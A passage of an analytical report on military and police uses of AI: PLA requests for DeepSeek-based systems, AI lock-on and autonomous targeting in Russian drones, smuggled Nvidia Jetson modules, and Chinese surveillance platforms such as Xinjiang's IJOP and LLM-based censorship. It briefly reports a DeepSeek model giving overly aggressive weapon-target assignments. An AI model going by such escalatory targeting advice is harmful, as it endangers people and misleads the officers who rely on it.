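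McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems, and another for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. They conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial LLMs, but their examples are requests, and they acknowledge that such documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. In April 2026 they said that a fuller CSET study of PLA purchases of LLMs was forthcoming. It does not appear to have come out by early December, so there is still no public count of these requests comparable to the one for 2023 and 2024.

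There is better evidence that the PLA is buying machines to run AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that appears to earn much of its revenue from AI hardware contracts with the PLA and other defence bodies, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars). Its machines run mainly on Huawei processors. Awarding a contract for servers is a larger commitment than requesting a trial, but servers can run many programs, and the contracts don't show which ones officers use.

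### The House committees' report and the visits to Zhipu

Five of the seven requests in the table come from a report that two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. Its purpose was political. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wanted American companies to stop relying on Chinese open-weight models, and they investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes the inquiry in those terms. In their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American networks bought for years despite official warnings and Congress then paid billions to remove.

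PLA purchases help that argument because they tie the models inside American apps to a foreign army, so the chairmen had a reason to pick the most alarming notices. The notices could still be accurate, and they resemble the ones that CSET and Jamestown found independently, but we can't infer from the chairmen's selection what the PLA mostly uses LLMs for. The medical request is useful partly because it does little to support their case.

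The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. According to IANS, the committees inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau had a channel to Zhipu. They did not say what the two sides discussed.

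The visitors might have been working on cyber weapons with Zhipu's engineers, but they might also have been customers who wanted technical support. The PLA had asked for Zhipu's models for an office network as early as October 2024. The chairmen may know more than they published, since the report has a classified annex and, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the investigation drew on classified briefings. On the public evidence, the visits suggest a relationship but do not yet show a request, a prototype or a system in service.

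### What PLA writers doubt about LLMs

Chinese military researchers have published both enthusiastic and sceptical papers about DeepSeek, and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed a selection. One enthusiastic paper put DeepSeek at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, small enough to run on platforms such as drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio is at best an estimate.

The most serious complaint is about DeepSeek's V3 model, whose tactical outputs were sometimes unstable or high-risk. It sometimes matched weapons to targets more aggressively than the researchers thought sensible. Researchers elsewhere saw similar escalation when LLMs played national leaders, but here the advice concerns particular targets. An officer in a hurry might approve it without noticing that it is too aggressive.

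The writers describe V3 as more compact than DeepSeek's R1 and so better suited to small unmanned platforms, though weaker at reasoning. But the full versions of both models have 671 billion parameters, far too many for a small drone. The writers may have meant a cut-down version of V3, in which case their complaint about its reasoning may apply less to the full model, which a headquarters could run in a data centre.

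Defence institutes also found that response times varied and results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. A command system has to work in those conditions, because an enemy will attack the network.

The same evaluations used small samples. If a laboratory runs a model through 20 scenarios and sees no bad target assignments, the true rate of bad assignments could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The laboratory would need about 300 clean runs to bring that limit down to 1%, and even then the limit would apply only to scenarios like the ones it had tested, while a war would produce others.

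Other analysts worry about leaks and manipulation. An enemy can download the same open weights and search for inputs that fool the model. Running the model on a closed network keeps users' questions from reaching outsiders, but a model trained on secret documents may still reveal them to unauthorized users. Supporters of DeepSeek propose checks on the model, watermarks to trace leaks, and stricter log-ins. The last two may help with leaks, but they would not make target assignments less aggressive.

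These papers come from academies and research institutes and are not orders from commanders. Still, some of the institutions that promote DeepSeek also say that PLA testing must confirm its advantages and that humans must keep authority over it. Their concerns, including whether the models are stable, fit the pattern of small trial purchases and suggest that the PLA does not yet trust the models with targeting.

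### What is known to be in service

The clearest statement of actual use comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. In May 2025 he said that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. By his account, the arms industry is using an LLM, but this does not show that any combat unit is.

The Chinese company DataExa launched its Tianji military LLM in 2023 to answer questions, plan missions, allocate forces, optimise operations and compile intelligence. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the largest version has at least 130 billion parameters and appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. That is plausible, since 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the six chips hold 384. China Technosphere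 also reports that a PLA body uses the model, but this could mean anything from daily use to a trial in one office. There is no public measure of how well Tianji plans missions.

In *Artificial Eyes*, the American security company Recorded Future judged that the PLA had designed generative AI tools for intelligence work and had "likely procured" some. The full study, Recorded Future (2025), describes PLA patent applications for software that would write reports from open sources, process satellite images and extract events from text. The company also judged that Chinese developers very likely adapted models from Meta and OpenAI as well as domestic ones. Applicants can file for a patent without having built the software, so apart from whatever the PLA has bought, these tools are somewhere between a plan and a prototype.

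The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (December 2025), described Beijing as catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). It also noted advances in China's military AI programmes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Neither finding shows how many PLA units use AI in their daily work. A strong civilian industry gives the PLA better models to choose from, but officers still have to connect them to secret data, test them and learn when to ignore them.

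Parades and exercises could in principle provide the missing evidence. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, but spectators can't see which software it runs or whether it works without a human operator. An exercise is more informative if the army reports results with and without the software. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave a rough comparison of this kind, but there is no public equivalent for a PLA unit.

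*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, November 2026) draws on interviews with operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, whose forces meet the PLA at sea and in the air. It concludes that the PLA could face serious challenges with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking targets it has not planned for. It also calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel".

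The PLA's requests for AI cover many of the same problems, which makes sense because an army asks for help where it is weak. The overlap also suggests that the software the PLA has bought so far has not removed these weaknesses. The evidence is indirect, though. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance studies that focus on China's strengths. Foreign crews can see how a Chinese ship behaves in peacetime, but not what is on its screens.

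Better software also could not fix some of the weaknesses they describe. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and disagreement between them could slow decisions in combat. The PLA has purged many senior officers, and it is unclear whether their replacements are as capable. Jones and colleagues also say corruption may lead to falsified training certificates and evaluation reports. If officers falsify an AI system's test results too, the PLA may not know how well the system works.

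## Do military drones depend on frontier models or advanced chips?

When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the pilot loses the video feed and control of the drone. Both sides in Ukraine jam heavily, so Russian engineers have moved some of the pilot's work onto the drone. Most of this software is tiny compared with an LLM, and it runs on processors that cost a few hundred dollars or less. Frontier models and data-centre chips matter more to the headquarters that commands many drones and to the laboratories that develop their software.

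### Four jobs for AI on a drone

A drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground along its route. Conventional image-matching software can do this, and the neural networks that do it better typically have a few million parameters.

Locking on to a target in the last stretch of flight can take even less computing power. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software steers to keep that patch of the picture in the centre, without having to identify the object.

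Recognising targets independently is harder because no pilot has marked them. The drone needs a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and classifies it. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a free detector released in 2020. The standard versions of YOLOv5 have about 2 million to 87 million parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion, more than 7,000 times as many as the largest YOLOv5 version.

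Coordinating many drones is easy in some settings and very hard in others. Light shows fly thousands of drones with little or no AI, because each one follows a planned route and nobody shoots at it. In war, drones have to divide up targets and adjust when some are lost. Simple spacing rules can hold a formation together, and conventional scheduling software can assign the targets. An LLM could take a commander's order in ordinary language, split it into tasks and revise the plan as reports come in. Frontier models are obviously useful for that kind of planning, but much less useful for the other work a drone does.

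### How much computing a drone can carry

Investigators have repeatedly found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and cameras, in Russian drones. The table compares a mid-range Jetson Orin with the H100, the data-centre chip that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025. The figures come from Nvidia's published specifications, with the Jetson at its original settings.

| | Jetson Orin NX | H100 | Ratio |
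|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second (8-bit) | 100 trillion | 3,958 trillion | 40 |
| Memory | 16 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 5 |
| Data read from memory per second | 102 gigabytes | 3,350 gigabytes | 33 |
| Maximum power | 25 watts | 700 watts | 28 |

The small version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that comes to half a trillion operations a second, or 0.5% of the Jetson's peak. The largest standard version needs about 6%. Real programs never reach the peak, but a Jetson can clearly run a detector on live video with capacity left for navigation.

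Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the LLM R1 takes up 336 gigabytes, or 21 times the Jetson's memory. Five H100s could hold it. A small LLM with 7 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and would fit on the Jetson. But the processor has to read the whole model from memory to generate each word or part of a word, so it could produce at most about 29 words or parts of words a second. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in the time the model takes to write one short sentence. A small LLM on board might interpret a changed order, but it would be too slow to steer the drone.

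CSIS likewise concludes that drones cannot use the most advanced chips. A drone maker could not use an H100 on a small drone even if the US did not restrict sales of the chip.

### Russian drones that keep flying when the link fails

The most widespread AI on Russian drones is also the simplest. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the operator fails. It does not classify the object. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya ("lightning"), a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, has basic AI functions of this kind. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed the Molniya in garages, and the Russian government then paid for mass production.

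Drones can also be controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, but the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives and batteries. The software makes a drone resistant to jamming without these drawbacks, and it needs no frontier model and very little computing.

The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. The Lancet, an older and more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. These launch figures show that AI lock-on is in regular use, but CSIS gives no hit rates. At $5,000, a Molniya needs only a tenth of the Lancet's hit rate to cost the same per hit, so Russia could sensibly prefer it even if it misses far more often.

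To measure what the AI adds, an analyst would need to compare the same drone with the lock-on switched on and off, under similar jamming and with similar pilots. CSIS concludes that training, and not hardware alone, determines battlefield results, and Russia has expanded its drone schools at the same time as its onboard AI.

Manufacturers' claims are less reliable than such a test. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has reported hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one of these hits told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

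### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks selected the final target. The drone never reached the target because it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

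Several findings support the claim that no human was in control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This alone would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The code is stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts could read it because the computer was unencrypted, and they said it showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. The computer also held terrain images for navigation.

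Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons. The Times reporters saw two other wrecked drones with the same kind of computer, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. According to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the reporting was false but withheld a rating.

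Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with a fully autonomous system. Ukraine may have used such drones two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If that is right, a small wartime programme could build such drones well before the newest models existed.

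The V2U is Russia's more ambitious design. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. This is good evidence that Russia now uses some of them without an operator. CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. It presents this as autonomous group behaviour. But V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

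It is also uncertain whether V2Us coordinate by sight. They have flown in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and after losing one drone the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests that the onboard cameras recognise the markings but cannot confirm this. Even if they do, the drones would need only a detector and simple spacing rules to coordinate this way.

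Thousands of cheap drones built in garages have reached the front, but Russia's more ambitious plans for swarms have shown no public results. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large uncrewed aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Grom was still in development in 2024, and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS could not confirm that Russia had used a swarm of this kind. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

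### Iranian designs with Russian additions

Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, and the expertise to build it. Russia now produces its own version, the Geran-2. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson computer in one upgraded Geran-2 and believes it lets the drone recognize targets and guide itself in the final approach. A Ukrainian general described a similar variant, the MS001, in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

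These drones have Iranian airframes with what look like Russian upgrades. CSIS attributes the computer-vision features to Russian engineers and calls Iran's part in them unclear, though the two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. Iran may now be receiving the upgraded technology from Russia. According to reports from 2026, Iran used Russian-built Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates. Only some Geran-2s have onboard AI, and CSIS does not say whether those did. If Russia does supply the AI versions, Iran could gain target recognition without developing a model or buying a chip from an American company.

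### Chinese swarms and robot vehicles

Most of the evidence on China consists of procurement requests, patents and laboratory work. According to the Taipei Times, Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents in which the Chinese military tried to add AI to drones so they could recognise and track targets or fly together with little human help.

Two papers describe models small enough to run outside a data centre. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology reported in 2024 that they had used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones. The smaller model analyses live video and supports navigation and targeting even when the drone has lost contact. In 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated maritime operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters describes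 both cases in a review of distillation in Chinese military research, published by AsiaOne. Reuters identifies American models used in some of the other papers, but not in these two.

Both papers deal with the kind of recognition that Russia already attempts in combat. The simulation is at the prototype stage, and a simulated sea lacks the salt, glare and deliberate deception of a real one. The 2024 paper is also hard to reconcile with Chinese defence leaders' public commitment to keep humans in control of weapons, because nobody can approve a drone's choice of target once it has lost contact.

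China's requests for coordination software are more ambitious. The PLA unit that wanted to control more than 80 aircraft across more than 200 miles was asking for command software. Probasco and colleagues note that such a system could quickly pass information from the aircraft that finds a target to the one that fires. Another request, for a system to coordinate autonomous vehicles, specified support for deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Neither description mentions an LLM. Scheduling 80 aircraft is a large but familiar computing problem, and staying in contact with them across 200 miles despite jamming may be harder.

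The request McFaul and Bresnick found for "unmanned cluster" command software mentions DeepSeek by name. They think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms. The model would presumably run at a headquarters or in a command vehicle, interpreting orders and proposing tasks, while smaller programs on the drones do the flying. Beihang University has filed a patent that uses DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, military shorthand for drones and light aircraft. So some Chinese swarm work is for defence against drones.

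Norinco's P60 ground vehicle, which carries out support tasks, is the best-known example of DeepSeek in a military machine. A vehicle has more room and electrical power than a small drone, so it could carry a larger model. But the P60 travels at 50 km/h, so it would cover about 28 metres while waiting two seconds for a language model to answer. Norinco also unveiled it only about a month after DeepSeek released R1, so other software probably does the driving. DeepSeek may do little more than interpret instructions or help to plan. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about its use of AI.

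China has also used armed robot dogs from the company Unitree in military drills, according to images in state media. The images don't show how much the dogs do without a human operator.

### Can export controls keep small processors out of drones?

Jackson reports that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. In August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reported in *War&Sanctions* (2026) that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, which it said "may indicate" the use of AI. Markings on the module date it to March 2025, according to The Insider, so Russia has not just been using up stock from before Nvidia's direct sales ended.

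The modules are hard to control because they are small, cheap, and widely used by civilians. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell them in Russia, but that many resellers stock them and it cannot track each device. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also stresses that such technology is hard to deny to an adversary. Hong Kong is one known route into Russia. Jackson, a lawyer who has traced the supply chain, cites customs data, reported by Reuters in 2024, showing that Hong Kong firms sent Russia about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods between August and December 2023, including older Jetson computers. The figure covers all Nvidia goods, and the records do not show that every shipment was illegal.

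Even so, the sum gives a sense of scale, at about $3.5 million a month. If a module costs $500, fitting one to each of the 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia launched in September 2025 would have cost $1.1 million. A trade of that size could pass through a few small resellers, and customs officers would be looking for boxes that could just as easily be going to a factory or a school.

American parts are common in Russian drones. CSIS identified 705 components relevant to AI in the drones that Ukraine had recovered by January 2026. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Companies based in China made less than 9% of all 705 components, but Western parts reach Russia mainly through Chinese and Hong Kong traders.

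These percentages overstate how much AI is involved. CSIS counted every processor that could run AI software, whether or not it did. By November 2026, Ukraine's database of parts from all Russian weapons held 6,377 records, and Jackson found that only nine were for Nvidia parts. Each record describes a type of component found in a weapon and may stand for many copies, so those nine could still cover parts used in thousands of drones. But most of the American processors in the CSIS count are clearly not Nvidia AI computers.

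Controls can still raise the module's price. At several hundred dollars, the module more than doubles the cost of a $300 drone, which may be one reason the ordinary Molniya uses simpler homing. If smuggling doubled the module's price, Russia might put it on fewer cheap drones, but the extra cost would make no difference to its use in cruise missiles.

American officials are considering tighter export rules for Jetson processors but have not decided which Jetson models, if any, the rules would cover, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), which does not name its source. A buyer that gave up Jetson would have to revise and retest its software, and Chinese alternatives may be slower.

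How much that slowness matters depends on the job. A detector that uses a few percent of a Jetson's peak performance could run on a much weaker processor, so the American module's added capability may be mostly a convenience. But CSIS notes that delays of milliseconds can decide whether a fast attack succeeds. A slower chip might be good enough to find a parked lorry but not to follow a moving one.

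### What data-centre chips can add

The restrictions on data-centre chips might hinder the development of a drone's software, though they cannot affect its onboard processor. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's AI developers also slows the PLA. If they are right, the PLA's software for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles would be weaker.

Training a recognition model takes too little computing for this argument to have much force. Ultralytics, which publishes YOLOv5, says that training it takes between one and eight days on a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering said in a June 2025 patent that it had trained a system for detecting targets in satellite or aerial images on Nvidia's restricted A100s, according to the Taipei Times, though an older card might have done the job more slowly. Kronshtadt sells a system for retraining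 image-recognition models that comes in a version for units in the field, so the company at least believes that customers can do this work outside a data centre.

Russia is the best test of whether military drones need a strong AI industry. It has put AI lock-on into mass production and sent drones into combat that select their own targets, neither of which required a frontier model. In its national strategy, Russia accepts that it lacks advanced computing and does not aim for frontier AI, CSIS reports. It plans to expand domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop equals between 1,000 and 15,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations, which is far less than a single large American data centre has.

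Larger models could still improve small ones through distillation, which can make a small model more accurate without making it bigger. Large models can also label pictures, generate artificial training images and write control software. This helps a laboratory, especially one with few pictures of the ships or vehicles it wants to recognise. But Chinese developers already have capable open-weight models for this work, so a restriction would affect the drones only if it made the next generation of large models noticeably worse.

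Data-centre chips matter most for the large groups of drones that China wants to command. Reinforcement learning may require millions of simulated battles, and running a large language model for many commanders at once takes far more hardware than running a detector. A chip shortage could slow both, but these are among the least tested uses of drones, and the PLA's plans for them are still mostly requests and patents. Command from a data centre also depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and a drone that loses the link has to rely on its existing orders and the software it can carry.

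## How do authoritarian states use AI to watch their populations, and what do language models add?

The main problem for police is the volume of information, since street cameras have mains power and a cable and so avoid the limits that weight and jamming put on a drone's computer. Cameras, phones and local officials produce far more information than anyone can read, and nearly all of it concerns people the police have no interest in. Chinese police had automated part of the work of sorting this information years before ChatGPT, with image recognition, databases and simple rules. Language models can search and read much of the rest, but most police forces that have them still seem to be testing them or using them for paperwork.

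### From the camera to the police officer

A camera with face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts a control room when it finds a close match. China publishes no full count of its cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentions an estimate of 600 million. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) quotes a similar figure from a market forecast, which expected the number to grow from 176 million in 2016 to 626 million by 2020. That forecast included cameras in private spaces, so it is a poor guide to how many the police can watch.

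Phone records can show where people go even when no camera recognises them. During the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and visited them at home. Phone location data is one likely explanation.

A platform then joins the records, usually through each person's identity number. This is difficult because provincial police bureaus kept their data in separate systems. According to netaskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, a "smart policing" campaign set out to merge them in 2017. Some cities also built a "City Brain", which combines police data with data from ordinary city services. Shanghai's Pudong district has one that was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021 and tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. A 2023 tender for software for one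 of Pudong's towns required it to monitor crowds and raise an alarm, but did not specify which crowds should trigger one.

People still have to act on the system's alarms. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The newspaper had good reason to pick a success, and it did not say how many matches were false. "Grid workers" do much of the daily work. *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) describes them as community workers, typically paid, who each watch an assigned neighbourhood and report incidents through an app.

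### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

From late 2016 the Chinese government detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Up to a million people were in "political education" camps by 2019, according to credible estimates. China Electronics Technology Group, a radar maker with many PLA contracts, built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which helped officials choose whom to detain.

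Officials used the platform through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered a version from November 2017. The app showed what data officials had to collect and whom they had to investigate. Because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could not see everything the central system did with the data.

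The platform took data from cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers, parcel deliveries, petrol stations and electricity meters. Wi-Fi sniffers collected the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials added what they learned on home visits, including people's height in centimetres and the colour of their cars.

Much of the system seems to have worked through simple if-then rules. If the driver of a car was not its registered owner, for example, an official had to investigate. Other rules picked out people who used an unusual amount of electricity or left their registered area without permission. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had given up their smartphones and those who seldom used their front door. It also marked 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of these criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity.

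When a person was flagged, an official received a "mission" on their phone. The official visited and questioned the person, then filed a report, and officials decided whether to send the person to a camp. Courts and prosecutors appear to have had no part in the process.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) follows one case from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. The platform flagged a woman, whom the researchers call Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and her entry gave their length to the second. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Around the time of Ms T's detention, police had questioned her about this sister, who later heard that Ms T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The call record was enough for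 the flag, without any analysis of what the sisters said to each other.

Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of the detentions on the list. Even in those cases they did not allege that the detainee had committed or planned any violence.

Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a translation of another leaked document, covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained 706, so 67% lost their liberty. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the training centres provided vocational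 training to prevent terrorism.

What happened to flagged people depended heavily on where they lived. Officials locked up 92% of the people flagged in Hotan but only 32% of those flagged in Kizilsu. (The prefecture figures add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong, but the error is too small to explain the gap.) Both prefectures used the same platform. The people on their lists may have differed, but local officials were probably responsible for much of the gap.

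Ryan and colleagues write that police had orders to follow the platform without question, even though early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk. But an official who worked with it told Human Rights Watch that at one stage each locality had an arrest quota, and that to meet it officials detained drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, the official said, officials worn out by the number of checks asked leading questions of people the software had flagged and reported that everything was fine. Better software would not have changed much in either period, because officials were making these decisions for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

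The platform predates LLMs and used little advanced AI. The app could compare a face with an identity photo, using software from the Chinese company Face++, and some of the cameras recognised faces. An ordinary database could run the platform's rules, though Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did something more complex. The platform depended far more on staff than on AI. From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit and watch people at home.

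The same company later built a platform of the same type in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. A procurement document from January 2020 gives a price of 281 million yuan, or about $43 million. It is unclear how the police there use it.

### Searching video by written description

Police forces across China are upgrading the cameras they installed in the mid-2010s. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. The most important new function is searching footage by written description. With recent products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, an operator can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The previous system could search automatically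 only if the operator had a picture.

Such searches usually rely on an image-language model, which developers train on millions of captioned pictures until it converts a picture and a matching description into similar strings of numbers. The camera or a nearby server converts the image of each person it detects into such a string and stores it. When an officer types a description, the software converts the words in the same way and returns the pictures whose numbers are closest. Older software could also label clothing, but only from a list that engineers had fixed in advance. In a current tender, police in Datong request cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. Older software could do that, so an "AI upgrade" need not include a language model.

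Text search of video helps most after an incident, when police have a witness's description and hours of footage. Industry executives told Olcott that it was already saving police a lot of time in Hangzhou, where Hikvision has its headquarters. The executives sell the equipment and gave no figures for how many more people it helps police find.

The same products issue alerts for growing crowds, unauthorised entry and people lingering by bridges, who may be suicidal. In 2024, during a rise in sporadic street violence, Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, called for a move towards predictive policing. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese surveillance at Claremont McKenna College in California, told the newspaper that the old system is reactive and poor at understanding the intentions of people nobody is explicitly watching. A camera that detects a crowd forming gives police a few minutes'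 warning, but it is much less useful against a lone attacker who has told nobody his plans, because he looks like everyone else until he acts.

So far the upgrade is cheap compared with the original network. The town of Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras and their analysis software, or about 5,100 yuan per camera. In 12 tenders, budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If each of China's roughly 2,800 county-level districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 28 billion, less than a tenth of the 300 billion that analysts estimate the original network cost.

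A lack of money is also holding back the upgrade. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that collect their video. Others have fallen behind on existing bills. Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and a person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems. The cameras' chips don't seem to be an obstacle. Hikvision buys them from a Chinese company, Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, according to another person with direct knowledge.

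### Reading messages and censoring pictures

A keyword filter blocks any post that contains a banned word. Users get around it with a nickname, a similar-sounding character or a joke. An LLM reads the whole sentence, so it can recognise criticism that contains no banned word, and it can also recognise criticism in many pictures. When someone asked Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to President Xi Jinping, it ended the conversation at once. But Chinese engineers told Initium Media that human trainers have to keep guessing which euphemism will come next.

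As with Israel's Lavender list, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If one message in 10,000 is politically risky, a model that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 99 risky messages and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million. A censor can delete them all, though this annoys users. Police who want to question the senders need somebody to sort the messages first. Running a model on everyone's messages would also take a lot of computing power.

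Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent and Baidu sell it to other companies. In Baidu's version, models screen everything first and sort it into high-risk and ordinary queues. Human reviewers handle satire and coded speech, and their decisions become training data for the models. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements for reviewers from 2025 and found that the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Wages that low give companies little reason to automate the review of satire and coded speech, the hardest part of the work.

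They also tested how Chinese models treat political pictures. They asked several models to describe 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and Uyghur protests, along with control images, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's own international service. The same model on an American host answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Most of the blocking therefore came from a filter that Alibaba runs around the model, and the rest probably came from the model's training.

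A filter has to recognise a sensitive picture before it can block it, so this is good evidence that automatic recognition of political images is in use. The recognition is crude, though, since Qwen, accessed through Alibaba, answered only 85% of the prompts in a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. The test covers what a chatbot tells its users, so it doesn't measure how well police find such pictures in private chats.

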